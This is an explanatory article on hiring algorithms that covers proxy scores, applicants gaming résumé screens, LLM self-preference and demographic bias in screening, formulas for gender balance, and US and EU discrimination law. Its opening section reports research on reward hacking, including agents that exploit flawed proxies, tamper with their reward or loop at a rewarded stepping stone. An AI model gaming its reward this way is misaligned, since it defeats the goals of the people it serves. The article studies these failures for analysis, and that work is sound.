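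Skalse and colleagues prove that other unhackable proxies always exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem slightly by adding a condition that rules out a degenerate case. It also shows that an agent planning with an inaccurate model of its environment can prefer the worse policy even when its reward is correct.

Choosing five people from 100 is a finite problem, with 75,287,520 possible shortlists, so unhackable proxies exist for it, but the employer is very unlikely to have one. If a shortlist is worth the sum of its members, ranking a single pair of applicants in the wrong order makes the proxy hackable, because two shortlists can share four members and differ only in which of that pair they include. With r = 0.5, a third of the 4,950 pairs in the pool, or about 1,650, are in the wrong order. The proxy is therefore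 hackable, but its top five are still a full standard deviation better than the average applicant.

The definition is therefore too strict to tell an employer whether to use a score. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a proxy can be hackable without any hacking occurring. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes as less strict. Under this definition, hacking occurs when optimising a proxy gives a worse true result than some base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. The employer's base policy could be a lottery, which the r = 0.5 score easily beats, or the judgement of its current recruiters, which the score may not beat.

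The strict definition makes more sense for agents that search widely and act on what they find. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which other researchers built flawed rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so early success did not rule out later failure.

Small errors in a proxy can also matter more for agents that act over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose real goal is worth M but whose proxy also rewards it with M/20 for reaching a useful stepping stone. Collecting M sends the agent away for a very long time, so it scores highest on the proxy by staying at the stepping stone forever. This is a theorem about an invented environment, not a measurement, but a recruiting agent rewarded slightly for each interview it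 books might similarly keep booking interviews and never fill the job.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories of reward hacking, several of which require an agent to interfere with its reward or exploit bugs in its environment. A program that only returns a ranked list can do neither.

### Applicants who adapt

The more alarming results apply to ordinary screening software mainly because applicants can rewrite their résumés, even though the ranking model can't.

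Applicants who adapt to the score can benefit the employer. If the score depends on a programming test, for example, they may study programming. Adapting becomes a problem when applicants can raise their scores without becoming better at the job, and language models have made this very easy in written applications.

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert found that, before language models, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a programmer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring, because it took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. Once language models were widely used, tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker hired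 would complete it.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a tool that the site launched in April 2023, which writes a tailored letter in one click. The data cover 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs, roughly 51 per job. Workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained the most from the tool. After its launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still tailored their own letters lost much of the benefit.

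Cui and colleagues show that employers paid less attention to tailoring, and the job-completion result in Galdin and Silbert suggests that employers were right to do so. Both studies use the same website, so they are not independent evidence about other settings, such as graduate recruitment at a bank.

This kind of adaptation lowers r in the selection formula. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the mean goal of the top 5% drops from 1.03 to 0.52, although their scores on the new scale look as impressive as before. To get back to 1.03 by selecting harder, the employer would have to take about one applicant in 20,000.

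It is less clear how much employers lose in practice. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written proposals. The ablest fifth of workers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but employers were no worse off overall because wages fell by 5%. Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring, job completion or wages after the tool's launch. Employers turned to the site's reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. These scores are harder to fake, but they don't help employers judge newcomers, who don't have them yet.

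Not everyone expects the signal to disappear. *Labor market signals* (2026) also finds that language models help weaker applicants most, but mainly with standardised parts of the cover letter that matter little to recruiters, so the improvement doesn't win more interviews. Recruiters who learn that applicants use the models value good human-written letters more. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that generative AI can either flatten the differences between candidates or reveal skill more sharply, depending on conditions. A polished application could become better evidence of ability if able people benefit more from the tools, though the opposite seems to have happened on Freelancer.com.

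Adaptation by applicants probably had little to do with the failure at Amazon, because the project was secret and the people whose résumés were in its archive did not know a model would learn from their wording. By contrast, if a firm trains on résumés from before 2023 today, its held-out test measures r for applicants who wrote their own résumés, and the score may be much less informative about the people now applying.

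### Screening models that prefer their own writing

When the employer also uses a language model, applicants may gain by using the same one. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models write an opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger.

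After controls for writing quality, the larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries. This bias is the difference between how often a model picks its own version and how often it picks the human's, so 82% means it picks its own about 91% of the time. The models tended to favour their own summaries even where human judges preferred the human version. Preferences between different models' summaries were weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

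Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, each entered twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the screening model. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to get one of the four places, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Both versions of each candidate had the same qualifications, so all of this advantage was error in the proxy. Any applicant who guessed which model was screening could gain it by using that model to write their summary.

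The effect in real hiring is probably smaller, because real candidates differ in experience as well as prose. Newer models have replaced the ones in this experiment and may behave differently.

Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for LLaMA-3.3-70B. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's bias further, to 30%. The majority vote needs a more careful test, because replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have cut the bias from 82% to about 41%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from added noise, which also makes the ranking worse at finding good applicants.

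In the short research memo *How do AI-assisted human capital evaluations reshape opportunity?*, Botelho points out that applicants' adaptation and the uniformity of employers' criteria reinforce each other. Criteria that many employers share are easier to game, and the gamed applications become training data for the next model. Botelho gives no data on how strong this loop is, but a firm that trains a model on its own past shortlists would be exposed to it, because people who wrote for the old model would be over-represented among the positive examples.

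## Adding gender balance to the objective

A developer asked for "a better gender balance" has to add something to the objective, and the phrase doesn't specify what.

### Five formulas for one request

Write sᵢ for the score of applicant i and k for the number of places. An employer with no concern for balance picks the k applicants with the largest total score, Σsᵢ. Here are five ways to change that rule:

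| Reading of "balance" | Rule | What the employer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hard quota | Maximise Σsᵢ, with at least q women selected | Any limit on how much score a woman's place may cost |
| Minimum impact ratio | Maximise Σsᵢ, with (women's selection rate) / (men's selection rate) ≥ r | The same, plus control of the final mix, which depends on who applied |
| Penalty with weight λ | Maximise Σsᵢ − λ × (number of women short of k/2) | Up to λ points of score for each extra woman, and any guarantee of balance |
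| Separate cut-offs | Select a man if sᵢ ≥ t₁ and a woman if sᵢ ≥ t₂ | A common standard, and control of how many people get through |
| Value of learning | Select the k largest values of sᵢ + α × uᵢ, where uᵢ is the uncertainty in the score | Some good hires now, in exchange for information |

In the example of eight applicants and four jobs, the past-hire scores select A, B, C and E, of whom only E is a woman. A quota of two women replaces C with F. Three other rules make the same change: a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, a penalty with λ just above 0.15 (the gap between C's score and F's), and cut-offs of 0.75 for men and 0.55 for women. A developer who tested only this pool could easily think the four rules were interchangeable.

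Suppose six men and two women apply for the next four jobs. The quota takes both women, whatever their scores, and a third of the men, so the men have an impact ratio of 0.33. The minimum ratio requires only one woman, because one of the two women and three of the six men are both 50%. With λ at 0.2, a woman displaces a man only if her score is within 0.2 of his. The fixed cut-offs could let through all eight applicants or none.

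λ is hard to set, although the penalty looks like the most flexible of these. In the first pool, raising λ from 0.14 to 0.16 moves the women's impact ratio from 0.33 to 1, and raising it further changes nothing. Geden and Andrews (2021), who worked for a hiring vendor, mention this sensitivity to the chosen weights as a drawback of penalty methods in *Fair and Interpretable Algorithmic Hiring Using Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization*. Their alternative is to search for many scoring formulas at once and keep those that no other formula beats on both predicted performance and fairness. The employer then chooses from a list that shows how much predicted performance is lost for each gain in balance.

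The learning rule has no term for gender. It ranks F above C only if the employer is enough less certain about F than about C that α × (u for F − u for C) is more than 0.15. If the employer is as familiar with women's résumés as with men's, the rule does nothing for gender balance.

### A balanced list from the old target

Adding balance to a poor target variable gives a different result from replacing the target:

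| Rule | Selected | Women | Mean past-hire score | Mean predicted performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-hire score | A, B, C, E | 1 | 0.7125 | 0.63 |
| Past-hire score, at least two women | A, B, E, F | 2 | 0.675 | 0.6425 |
| Predicted performance | A, B, E, G | 2 | 0.65 | 0.6875 |

The last two lists have the same number of women, so an audit of selection rates could not distinguish them. But the quota selects F, the woman who most resembles the people the firm used to hire, over G, who would probably do better work. The slight rise in performance, from 0.63 to 0.6425, is luck, because the quota ignores predicted performance, which happens to be 0.50 for F and 0.45 for C.

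A better target would not always produce balance either. If G's predicted performance were 0.40, ranking by performance would select A, B, E and F. If F's were also 0.40, C would take the fourth place and the firm would be back to one woman. An employer who wants both good performance and balance may have to change the target and add a constraint.

There is one case in which a balance term does repair the target. Xu and Zhang, in *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, consider a model that may not see which group an applicant belongs to but has to meet a minimum impact ratio. They show that the best such model ranks people by the expected outcome plus a bonus for probably belonging to the disadvantaged group. For women, in the notation used earlier, that is

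E[Y|X] + λ × P(W=1|X)

and a stricter ratio needs a larger λ. If managers have marked every woman down by b, the first term equals E[Q|X] − b × P(W=1|X). Setting λ equal to b then cancels the penalty and leaves E[Q|X], the quality of the person's work. But the employer gets λ from the ratio it wants to reach, and nothing makes that equal b. If λ is too small, part of the old penalty remains. If it is too large, women rank above men who do equally good work.

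The bonus is also unfair among women, because it favours those whose résumés suggest they are women. Suppose λ is 0.2. One woman has an expected outcome of 0.65 and a résumé that gives no clue to her sex, so P(W=1|X) is 0.5 and her total is 0.75. Another has an expected outcome of only 0.60, but her résumé mentions a women's college, which raises P(W=1|X) to 0.9 and her total to 0.78, so she ranks above the stronger candidate.

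Xu and Zhang simulated this effect using published figures on Black and white applicants in the United States. When the model made the final choice, the people it selected were on average 17.7% worse than those an ideal decision maker could have chosen by looking at each person's group. This gap comes from pursuing balance without looking at group membership, and a more exact estimate of Y would not remove it.

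### Interviewing people the firm knows less about

*Hiring as Exploration*, which Li and colleagues published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2026, gives the best evidence on the learning rule. Between January 2016 and April 2019, the firm in the study received 88,666 applications. Its recruiters rejected 95% of them at the résumé stage, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire. Interviews take skilled staff away from other work, so Li and colleagues judged applicants by whether the firm would hire them if it interviewed them.

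Their two algorithms start with the same estimate of this outcome, Y, from a logistic regression trained on the 2,617 people whom the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The estimate is modest. It ranks a person the firm hired above one it interviewed and didn't hire 64% of the time. The standard algorithm ranks people by this estimate alone, and the exploring algorithm by

estimate of Y + 1.96 × B(X), where B(X) = √((X − X̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (X − X̄))

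Here X̄ is the average applicant and V measures how much each characteristic varies in the training data. B(X) is therefore large for an applicant whose characteristics the firm has rarely seen, and the multiplier 1.96 puts the total at the top of a 95% confidence range. After every 100 applicants in 2018 and 2019, each algorithm added the outcomes of its choices to its data and updated its estimates. It could add outcomes only for applicants the recruiters had also interviewed, which probably slowed its learning.

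As the earlier comparison showed, the exploring algorithm more than doubled the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, while the standard one more than halved it. Both algorithms raised women's share, from 34% under the recruiters to 38% with the exploring algorithm and 41% with the standard one, which placed no value on learning. A likely reason exploring didn't help women more is that they made up a third of applicants and 34% of hires, so the firm was already familiar with them. Exploring might have a larger effect at an engineering company that has hired very few women, though nobody has tested that here.

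Nobody knows whether the firm would have hired the applicants it never interviewed. Li and colleagues therefore used three methods, each with a different weakness, to estimate the hiring yield, which is the share of interviewees the firm would hire.

- They looked only at people the firm did interview, and compared the algorithms with a model of the recruiters' preferences. Where the standard algorithm and this model disagreed, the firm hired 17–20% of the algorithm's favourites and 5–8% of the recruiters'. The comparison uses real outcomes but leaves out everyone whom the recruiters screened out.
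- They reweighted those outcomes to represent all applicants. If people with a certain profile had a 5% chance of an interview, each one who got an interview counts as 20. The estimated yields of 32% for the standard algorithm and 27% for the exploring one come from this method, which fails if recruiters were acting on useful information missing from the data.
- They used the random assignment of applications to strict and lenient screeners. Some people got an interview only because they drew a lenient screener. Among these borderline applicants, the firm was more likely to hire those with high scores from either algorithm. This method allows for hidden information, but only covers borderline cases.

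All three favour the algorithms over the recruiters. The exact yields deserve less confidence, since they depend on the second method.

Li and colleagues then removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm's inputs. The Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the yield fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. The algorithm rewards rarity, and most applicants were Asian. With this common characteristic removed, Asian applicants' less common schools and jobs made them count as more unusual.

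Li and colleagues also gave the standard algorithm a quota that required its choices to match the make-up of the applicant pool within each batch of 100. Its yield dropped to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They think the quota was too rigid, because it took roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch however strong or weak that batch was. This can't be the whole explanation. The firm interviewed just under six people per 100 applicants, so if five of the six places had kept a yield of 32% and the sixth had never produced a hire, the average would still have been about 27%. Perhaps matching the shares of the other groups in such small batches caused the rest of the loss. The result is a good argument against this quota but only a weak one against quotas applied over a whole year's hiring.

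The exploring algorithm does not guarantee such representation. In simulations where one group's applicants improved over time, it detected the improvement sooner than the standard algorithm and selected more of them. When Li and colleagues instead made a minority group's applicants worse, it selected far fewer of them.

"Was hired" is also a limited measure of quality. The firm's interviewers graded candidates on "cultural fit" as well as technical skill, and the hiring team then voted. If they favoured people like themselves, an algorithm could raise the yield by finding more such people. Li and colleagues accept this and claim only that the algorithms improve decisions by the firm's own standard. They couldn't train a model on job performance because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings.

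### A balanced shortlist and an unbiased manager

Many employers require balance only in the shortlist and leave the hiring manager free to choose anyone on it. The National Football League's Rooney Rule, for instance, requires teams to interview at least one ethnic minority candidate for a head coaching job.

Suppose the firm in the example treats A, B, E and F as a shortlist, and a manager who ignores sex hires two of them. If the manager uses the same criteria as the past-hire score, A and B, both men, get the jobs. If the manager can judge future performance, E and B get them.

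Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, generalise this. In their model, more men than women apply, and the two groups are equally good. The algorithm uses separate cut-offs for men and women so that half of the shortlist is female. Because there are fewer women to choose from, their cut-off is lower, and the women on the shortlist have lower algorithm scores on average. The manager then applies one cut-off to everyone on the shortlist. If the manager's scores correlate perfectly with the algorithm's, they show the same gap, and the manager's choices completely undo the balance. If the correlation is 0, the gap disappears and half of the hires are women.

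To see where real jobs fall, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology firms. They trained one model to predict who passed the résumé screen and another to predict whom the hiring manager would advance. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.43. It was higher in engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because technical skills are easier to read from a résumé.

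| Jobs where women were under half of applicants | Women among applicants | On the balanced shortlist | Among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |

The last column gives the model's prediction based on each job's estimated correlation. It suggests that a balanced shortlist delivers about half of the increase an employer might expect. It also means that a fall from 50% to 41% is not by itself evidence that managers discriminate against women.

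Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a shortlist that complements the manager, with equal numbers of men and women chosen so that the manager's predicted scores for them are as similar as possible. In simulations, this led to more women being hired than any of the six alternatives they tried, generally with little loss of quality, though they had no performance data and so simulated quality too. They also prove that less agreement between the algorithm and the manager usually produces better hires, provided each remains as accurate as before, because the second opinion adds more information. This is another reason for an employer not to train a screening model on its managers' past choices. But managers often want a tool that agrees with them, and some might start to doubt the women on a shortlist once they know about the rule, which Parasurama and Ipeirotis assume doesn't happen.

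Xu and Zhang study the same two stages but ask what a screening model should look for if people will interview the candidates it picks. Suppose Alice's quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Bob is equally likely to come from a curve centred on 3 or one centred on 6, so his mean is 4.5. A model that has to make the final choice should prefer Alice. But if an interview will reliably reject anyone below 4.5, Alice's expected quality given that she passes is 5.5 and Bob's is 6.1, so the firm may do better to interview Bob.

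Whether Bob is worth interviewing depends on what an interview costs, since he has only a 50% chance of passing, against 69% for Alice. Xu and Zhang assume that interviews are cheap when they derive their rule. When they require a minimum impact ratio, they make the same change to the balance formula. They now calculate both the expected outcome and the probability of belonging to the disadvantaged group for applicants who would pass the interview, and they apply the ratio to the people finally hired.

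They tested this on 7,890 employees of a Fortune 500 company, grouping them by race and measuring quality by supervisors' ratings. To reach 90% of the best possible quality, the usual algorithm had to send 27% of people to interview, while the screening version had to send 24%, or 11% fewer people. The simulated interviewers always picked the best people available, so the reduction at a real company may well be smaller. In *To hire the right job candidate, humans and machines should clear up* (2024), a University of Florida press release, Xu blames the problem on employers who "didn't specify the task clearly". An instruction to pick the best ten doesn't specify whether those ten will get jobs or interviews.

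### The merit objection

Opponents of balance rules argue that a job should go to the best applicant. C's score is 0.15 higher than F's, but under the quota C loses the job to F because he is a man, even if the employer has good intentions. *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) describes an imaginary university that sets different cut-offs in predicted grades for different groups. An auditor finds the system biased because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

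The usual reply is that the existing ranking isn't a neutral measure of merit. C's 0.70 measures how often the firm hired people like him, and his predicted performance is slightly lower than F's. The recruiters Li and colleagues studied were also poor at picking out the people their own firm would later hire.

This reply is right about the old ranking, but it doesn't show that selecting by sex would improve it. The best answer to C is that G would probably do the job better, a reason that doesn't depend on her being a woman. If the employer already has a good measure of performance, the merit objection to an extra balance term is serious. It is much weaker when managers have been marking women down, because a suitable λ then only offsets that markdown in the label. An employer who makes that argument should have some estimate of b, but few employers have one.

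Kasy's own objection is that most formal definitions of fairness treat merit as a person's contribution to the employer's profits. A company might decide not to promote a Black employee because an algorithm predicts that she will have children and be less available outside regular hours. These definitions count the decision as fair if the prediction is accurate and the company wants only profit. Kasy would instead judge the decision by its effect on people's welfare, giving extra weight to those who are worse off.

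On that view, balance can be worth having even when it lowers predicted performance. The position is coherent, but it replaces the employer's goal, and data on C, F and G can't settle whether to accept it. Much of the dispute over merit mixes this disagreement about goals with a question that is easier to resolve, whether the scores are any good.

### Using gender in selection under US and EU law

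Title VII forbids American employers to treat applicants differently because of their sex, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Geden and Andrews classify quotas as disparate treatment, and Parasurama and Ipeirotis also describe hiring quotas as prohibited. As Xu and Zhang point out, Congress in 1991 made it illegal to alter the results of employment tests on the basis of sex. The same provision specifically bans using different cut-off scores. Lawyers could argue about whether a résumé score is a "test", but the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply.

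Parasurama and Ipeirotis regard balanced shortlists as a "soft" policy that the law allows. That seems optimistic for a shortlist with separate cut-offs for men and women, since a man can lose an interview because of his sex. EEOC guidance from March 2025 includes selection for interviews and exclusion from a candidate pool among the decisions Title VII covers. An employer takes less legal risk by widening its advertising so that more women apply.

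Courts have allowed an exception for some voluntary plans. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court let a California agency consider sex as one factor in a promotion when none of its 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. Relying on that decision has become riskier since the Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) and held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups don't need extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim.

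Replacing sex with an estimate of sex may not solve the legal problem. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) quotes the Court's warning that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Fagan explains that universities may still use neutral criteria that correlate with race, provided they don't use them in order to select by race. The case concerned race in university admissions, but its reasoning would be awkward for an employer whose formula contains λ × P(W=1|X), because that term's only purpose is to favour people who are probably women.

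Changing the target from past hiring to job performance carries much less legal risk, because the employer has a business reason for it and never uses sex in the decision. The exploring algorithm is also easier to defend when it can't see race, ethnicity or gender. The version that more than doubled the Black and Hispanic share of interviews could see all three, which a US employer would have trouble justifying. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion against the federal selection guidelines doesn't reduce these legal risks, because it challenges the rules on unequal outcomes and leaves the ban on unequal treatment in place.

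EU law also bans direct and indirect sex discrimination in hiring, but it lets member states allow "positive action" for the under-represented sex. The EU's Court of Justice has set the limits in cases about public employers. It rejected automatic priority for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995), but accepted priority in *Marschall* (1997) if the employer also had to consider each male candidate's circumstances. In *Badeck* (2000) it accepted reserved interview places for qualified women, and in *Abrahamsson* (2000) it refused to let a university appoint a less qualified woman over a better qualified man. A European employer may therefore have more freedom than an American one to balance a shortlist, if national law allows it. It still could not give F the job over C if the past-hire score were a fair measure of qualifications.

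A separate 2022 directive on company boards gave large listed companies in the EU until 30 June 2026 to reach 40% of the under-represented sex among non-executive directors, or 33% among all directors. When two candidates are equally qualified, companies that miss the target must generally prefer the one from that sex.

A tie-break of this kind means setting λ in the penalty formula barely above zero, so that it changes the result only when two scores are equal. Scores with three decimal places are hardly ever equal, so an employer who wants to automate the rule first has to decide how close two scores must be to count the candidates as equally qualified.

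## When the objective is an instruction to a language model

An employer using a language model can ask for "the five most qualified, with a decent gender balance" without choosing a label, a cut-off or a value of λ. But that request doesn't specify how much a missing skill should count against three extra years of experience, or how much of either to give up for balance. The model makes these trade-offs anyway, through associations it acquired in training.

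A language model's scores also mean less than a classifier's, which can estimate how often the firm hired similar applicants. When a language model gives a résumé 7 out of 10, the 7 is only a likely continuation of a text containing the instruction, the job advert and the résumé, so changing any of these can change the score.

### The weights behind a hiring score

Researchers can estimate how a model trades one quality against another by varying the candidates systematically. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is in use at Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They built 10,800 profiles of French web developers from every combination of attributes such as skills, experience and daily rate, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. They prompted the model to give the probability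 of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10.

A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. These are some of the weights, measured from a strong candidate who matches the project in every respect:

| Change to the profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the client asked for | −2.25 |
| No record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Quite different technical skills | −0.7 |
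| Wants remote work when the client wants someone on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Woman's first name | +0.002 (not significant) |

Nobody wrote these weights down, so no employer could have debated them. Most look sensible, but the penalty for a low daily rate is odd. The model's explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience, although the profile already stated the person's experience. A client trying to save money would want a low rate to count in the person's favour.

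The request for a "probability of hiring" may be part of the reason. Taken literally, this probability is a prediction of what clients will do, which makes it similar to the "was hired" label, and it could include the chance that the freelancer turns the job down. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that asking for a "quality score" or a "fit assessment" might lead to different criteria, but they didn't test this. Their weights also come from one model working in French, and another model could have quite different ones.

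### Company culture and the "top 10%"

Employers usually give a model more than a résumé and a job title. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the effect of this extra text in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They used up to 120 real résumés from IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They then asked their seven main models whether to interview each candidate. Three were commercial (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4), and four had downloadable weights.

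Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias: a short reminder of the law, a strong warning that also ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups, an instruction to the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about equal opportunity. These seemed to work in a plain setting, at least for race, although GPT-4o still favoured women by about four percentage points.

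Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and a description of its culture from its public careers page. For the commercial models, the table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | Yes or no, plain setting | Yes or no, with Meta's culture text | Meta's text, brief reasoning first | The same, plus "top 10%" |
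|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4 in the first two columns, 3.5 Sonnet in the others) | 1.2 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

Among the open models, Meta's text produced an average gap of almost 12 points for Mistral Small 24B but only two for Gemma-2 27B. Mistral's gap reached nearly 15 points under individual instructions. Every clear gap that the added text produced favoured Black over White candidates or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. Even under the instruction that explicitly banned favouring disadvantaged groups, Gemini recommended interviews for 53% of Black candidates and 42% of White ones.

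Karvonen and Marks tested whether the diversity language on careers pages caused the gaps by deleting the part of Meta's text about varied backgrounds. The gaps stayed about the same size with only the remaining text, which is about moving fast, building things and long-term impact. Nobody has explained why text of this kind should produce them.

The "top 10%" instruction is less exact than it sounds. The prompt gave the company ten interview slots for more than 200 applicants, which is 5% at most, but described a successful candidate as being in roughly the top 10% of IT professionals. The model saw one résumé at a time, so it could not rank the applicants. With Meta's text and brief reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended interviews for 58% to 68% of candidates, depending on the anti-bias instruction, and GPT-4o for 9% to 28%. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone, so the table uses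 Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

With this selective prompt and the third anti-bias instruction, GPT-4o selected 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White candidates. The gap is only 6.3 points, but the impact ratio for White candidates is 0.50, far below the four-fifths threshold.

The anti-bias instructions also changed how many candidates the models recommended for interviews. With Meta's text and a yes-or-no answer, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended 59% of candidates after the legal reminder and 82% after the instruction to check for hidden assumptions. The same change lowered Gemini's rate from 63% to 43%. An employer who added the instruction about assumptions only to reduce bias would have loosened its hiring standard with one model and tightened it with the other.

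### Reasons that never mention race or sex

The models' written reasoning did not reveal these gaps. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also closely examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and again found nothing.

One of these pairs used the résumé of an IT specialist with a military background and an engineering degree. When the name was Tamika Williams, the explanation described the core skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it cited the military background and the lack of experience at modern technology companies, and recommended rejection. Either explanation alone would seem reasonable to a recruiter. The problem appears only when someone compares the two, as in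 a paired-résumé test.

Tan and colleagues, who studied anonymised résumés in Singapore, also asked models for a short rationale before each decision. Averaged over 18 models, this slightly widened the differences between demographic groups, though some models improved and others got worse. But with Karvonen and Marks's prompts, brief reasoning reduced the gaps, and adding the selectivity instruction brought them back. These results don't support relying on written reasons to make decisions fairer, though employers may have other uses for them.

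### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's activations. An activation is the long list of numbers that a layer of the model uses to represent a word or word fragment as it processes text. Earlier research had found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists.

To find the direction for race at one layer, they averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. They subtracted one average from the other, scaled the result, and normalised it to a vector u of length 1. The product v·u then measures how far an activation v points in that direction. If r₊ and r₋ are the two averages, the midpoint between the groups is

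b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u)

and the edit replaces every activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if the two groups average 3 and 1 along this direction, the edit sets every activation to 2 along it. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every layer and for every piece of text. They took the directions from invented decision scenarios, so the edits were not guaranteed to work on real résumés.

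With Meta's text, Mistral's average race gap fell from 11.6 points to 0.6 points in the opposite direction, and its average gender gap fell from 6.8 to 2.4. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, the open models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over members from Georgetown and Emory by two to eight points. Afterwards, the average gaps were close to two points or less. The edit lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

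These averages make the edit look somewhat more effective than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. The edit also made this model recommend more candidates overall. Before the edit, it recommended interviews for 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates, and afterwards for about 67% of both. If the edit had only removed the effect of race, the rate would probably have fallen between the first two figures. An employer using the edited model would need to check whether the additional candidates are suitable.

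The method also requires access to the model's weights. An employer who rents a commercial model can change the prompt, remove information from the résumé, or choose another model, but can't normally edit activations.

### The wording of the job advert

The job advert is part of the input too, and an employer may write it with human readers in mind. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) changed the adverts and kept the candidates the same. For gender, they wrote 20 adverts in "agentic" language, with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 in "communal" language, with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". For race, they wrote 20 pairs of adverts with the same job titles. One advert in each pair used inclusive language, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style",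 which can be code for excluding people.

Six small open models then rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The effect size in the last column is 0 if the two kinds of advert get similar scores and 1 if the second kind always gets the higher score.

| Candidate | Agentic or "cultural fit" advert | Communal or inclusive advert | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
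| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.31 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Black | 6.25 | 8.45 | 0.74 |
| Hispanic | 6.41 | 8.38 | 0.76 |
| Asian | 6.69 | 8.26 | 0.65 |
| White | 6.16 | 7.16 | 0.32 |

An effect size of 0.31 means that, for a woman, a randomly chosen communal advert scores higher than a randomly chosen agentic one about 65% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

In the gender experiment, the job titles changed along with the wording. The agentic adverts were for jobs such as senior sales strategist, and the communal ones were for jobs such as patient care coordinator. To separate the effect of the titles from that of the wording, Kitahara and Yamaguchi repeated the test with the titles hidden. The difference for women fell only from about 0.8 points to 0.7. When only the titles were shown, the difference was not significant. But the descriptions still concerned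 different kinds of work, so the test doesn't completely isolate the style of writing.

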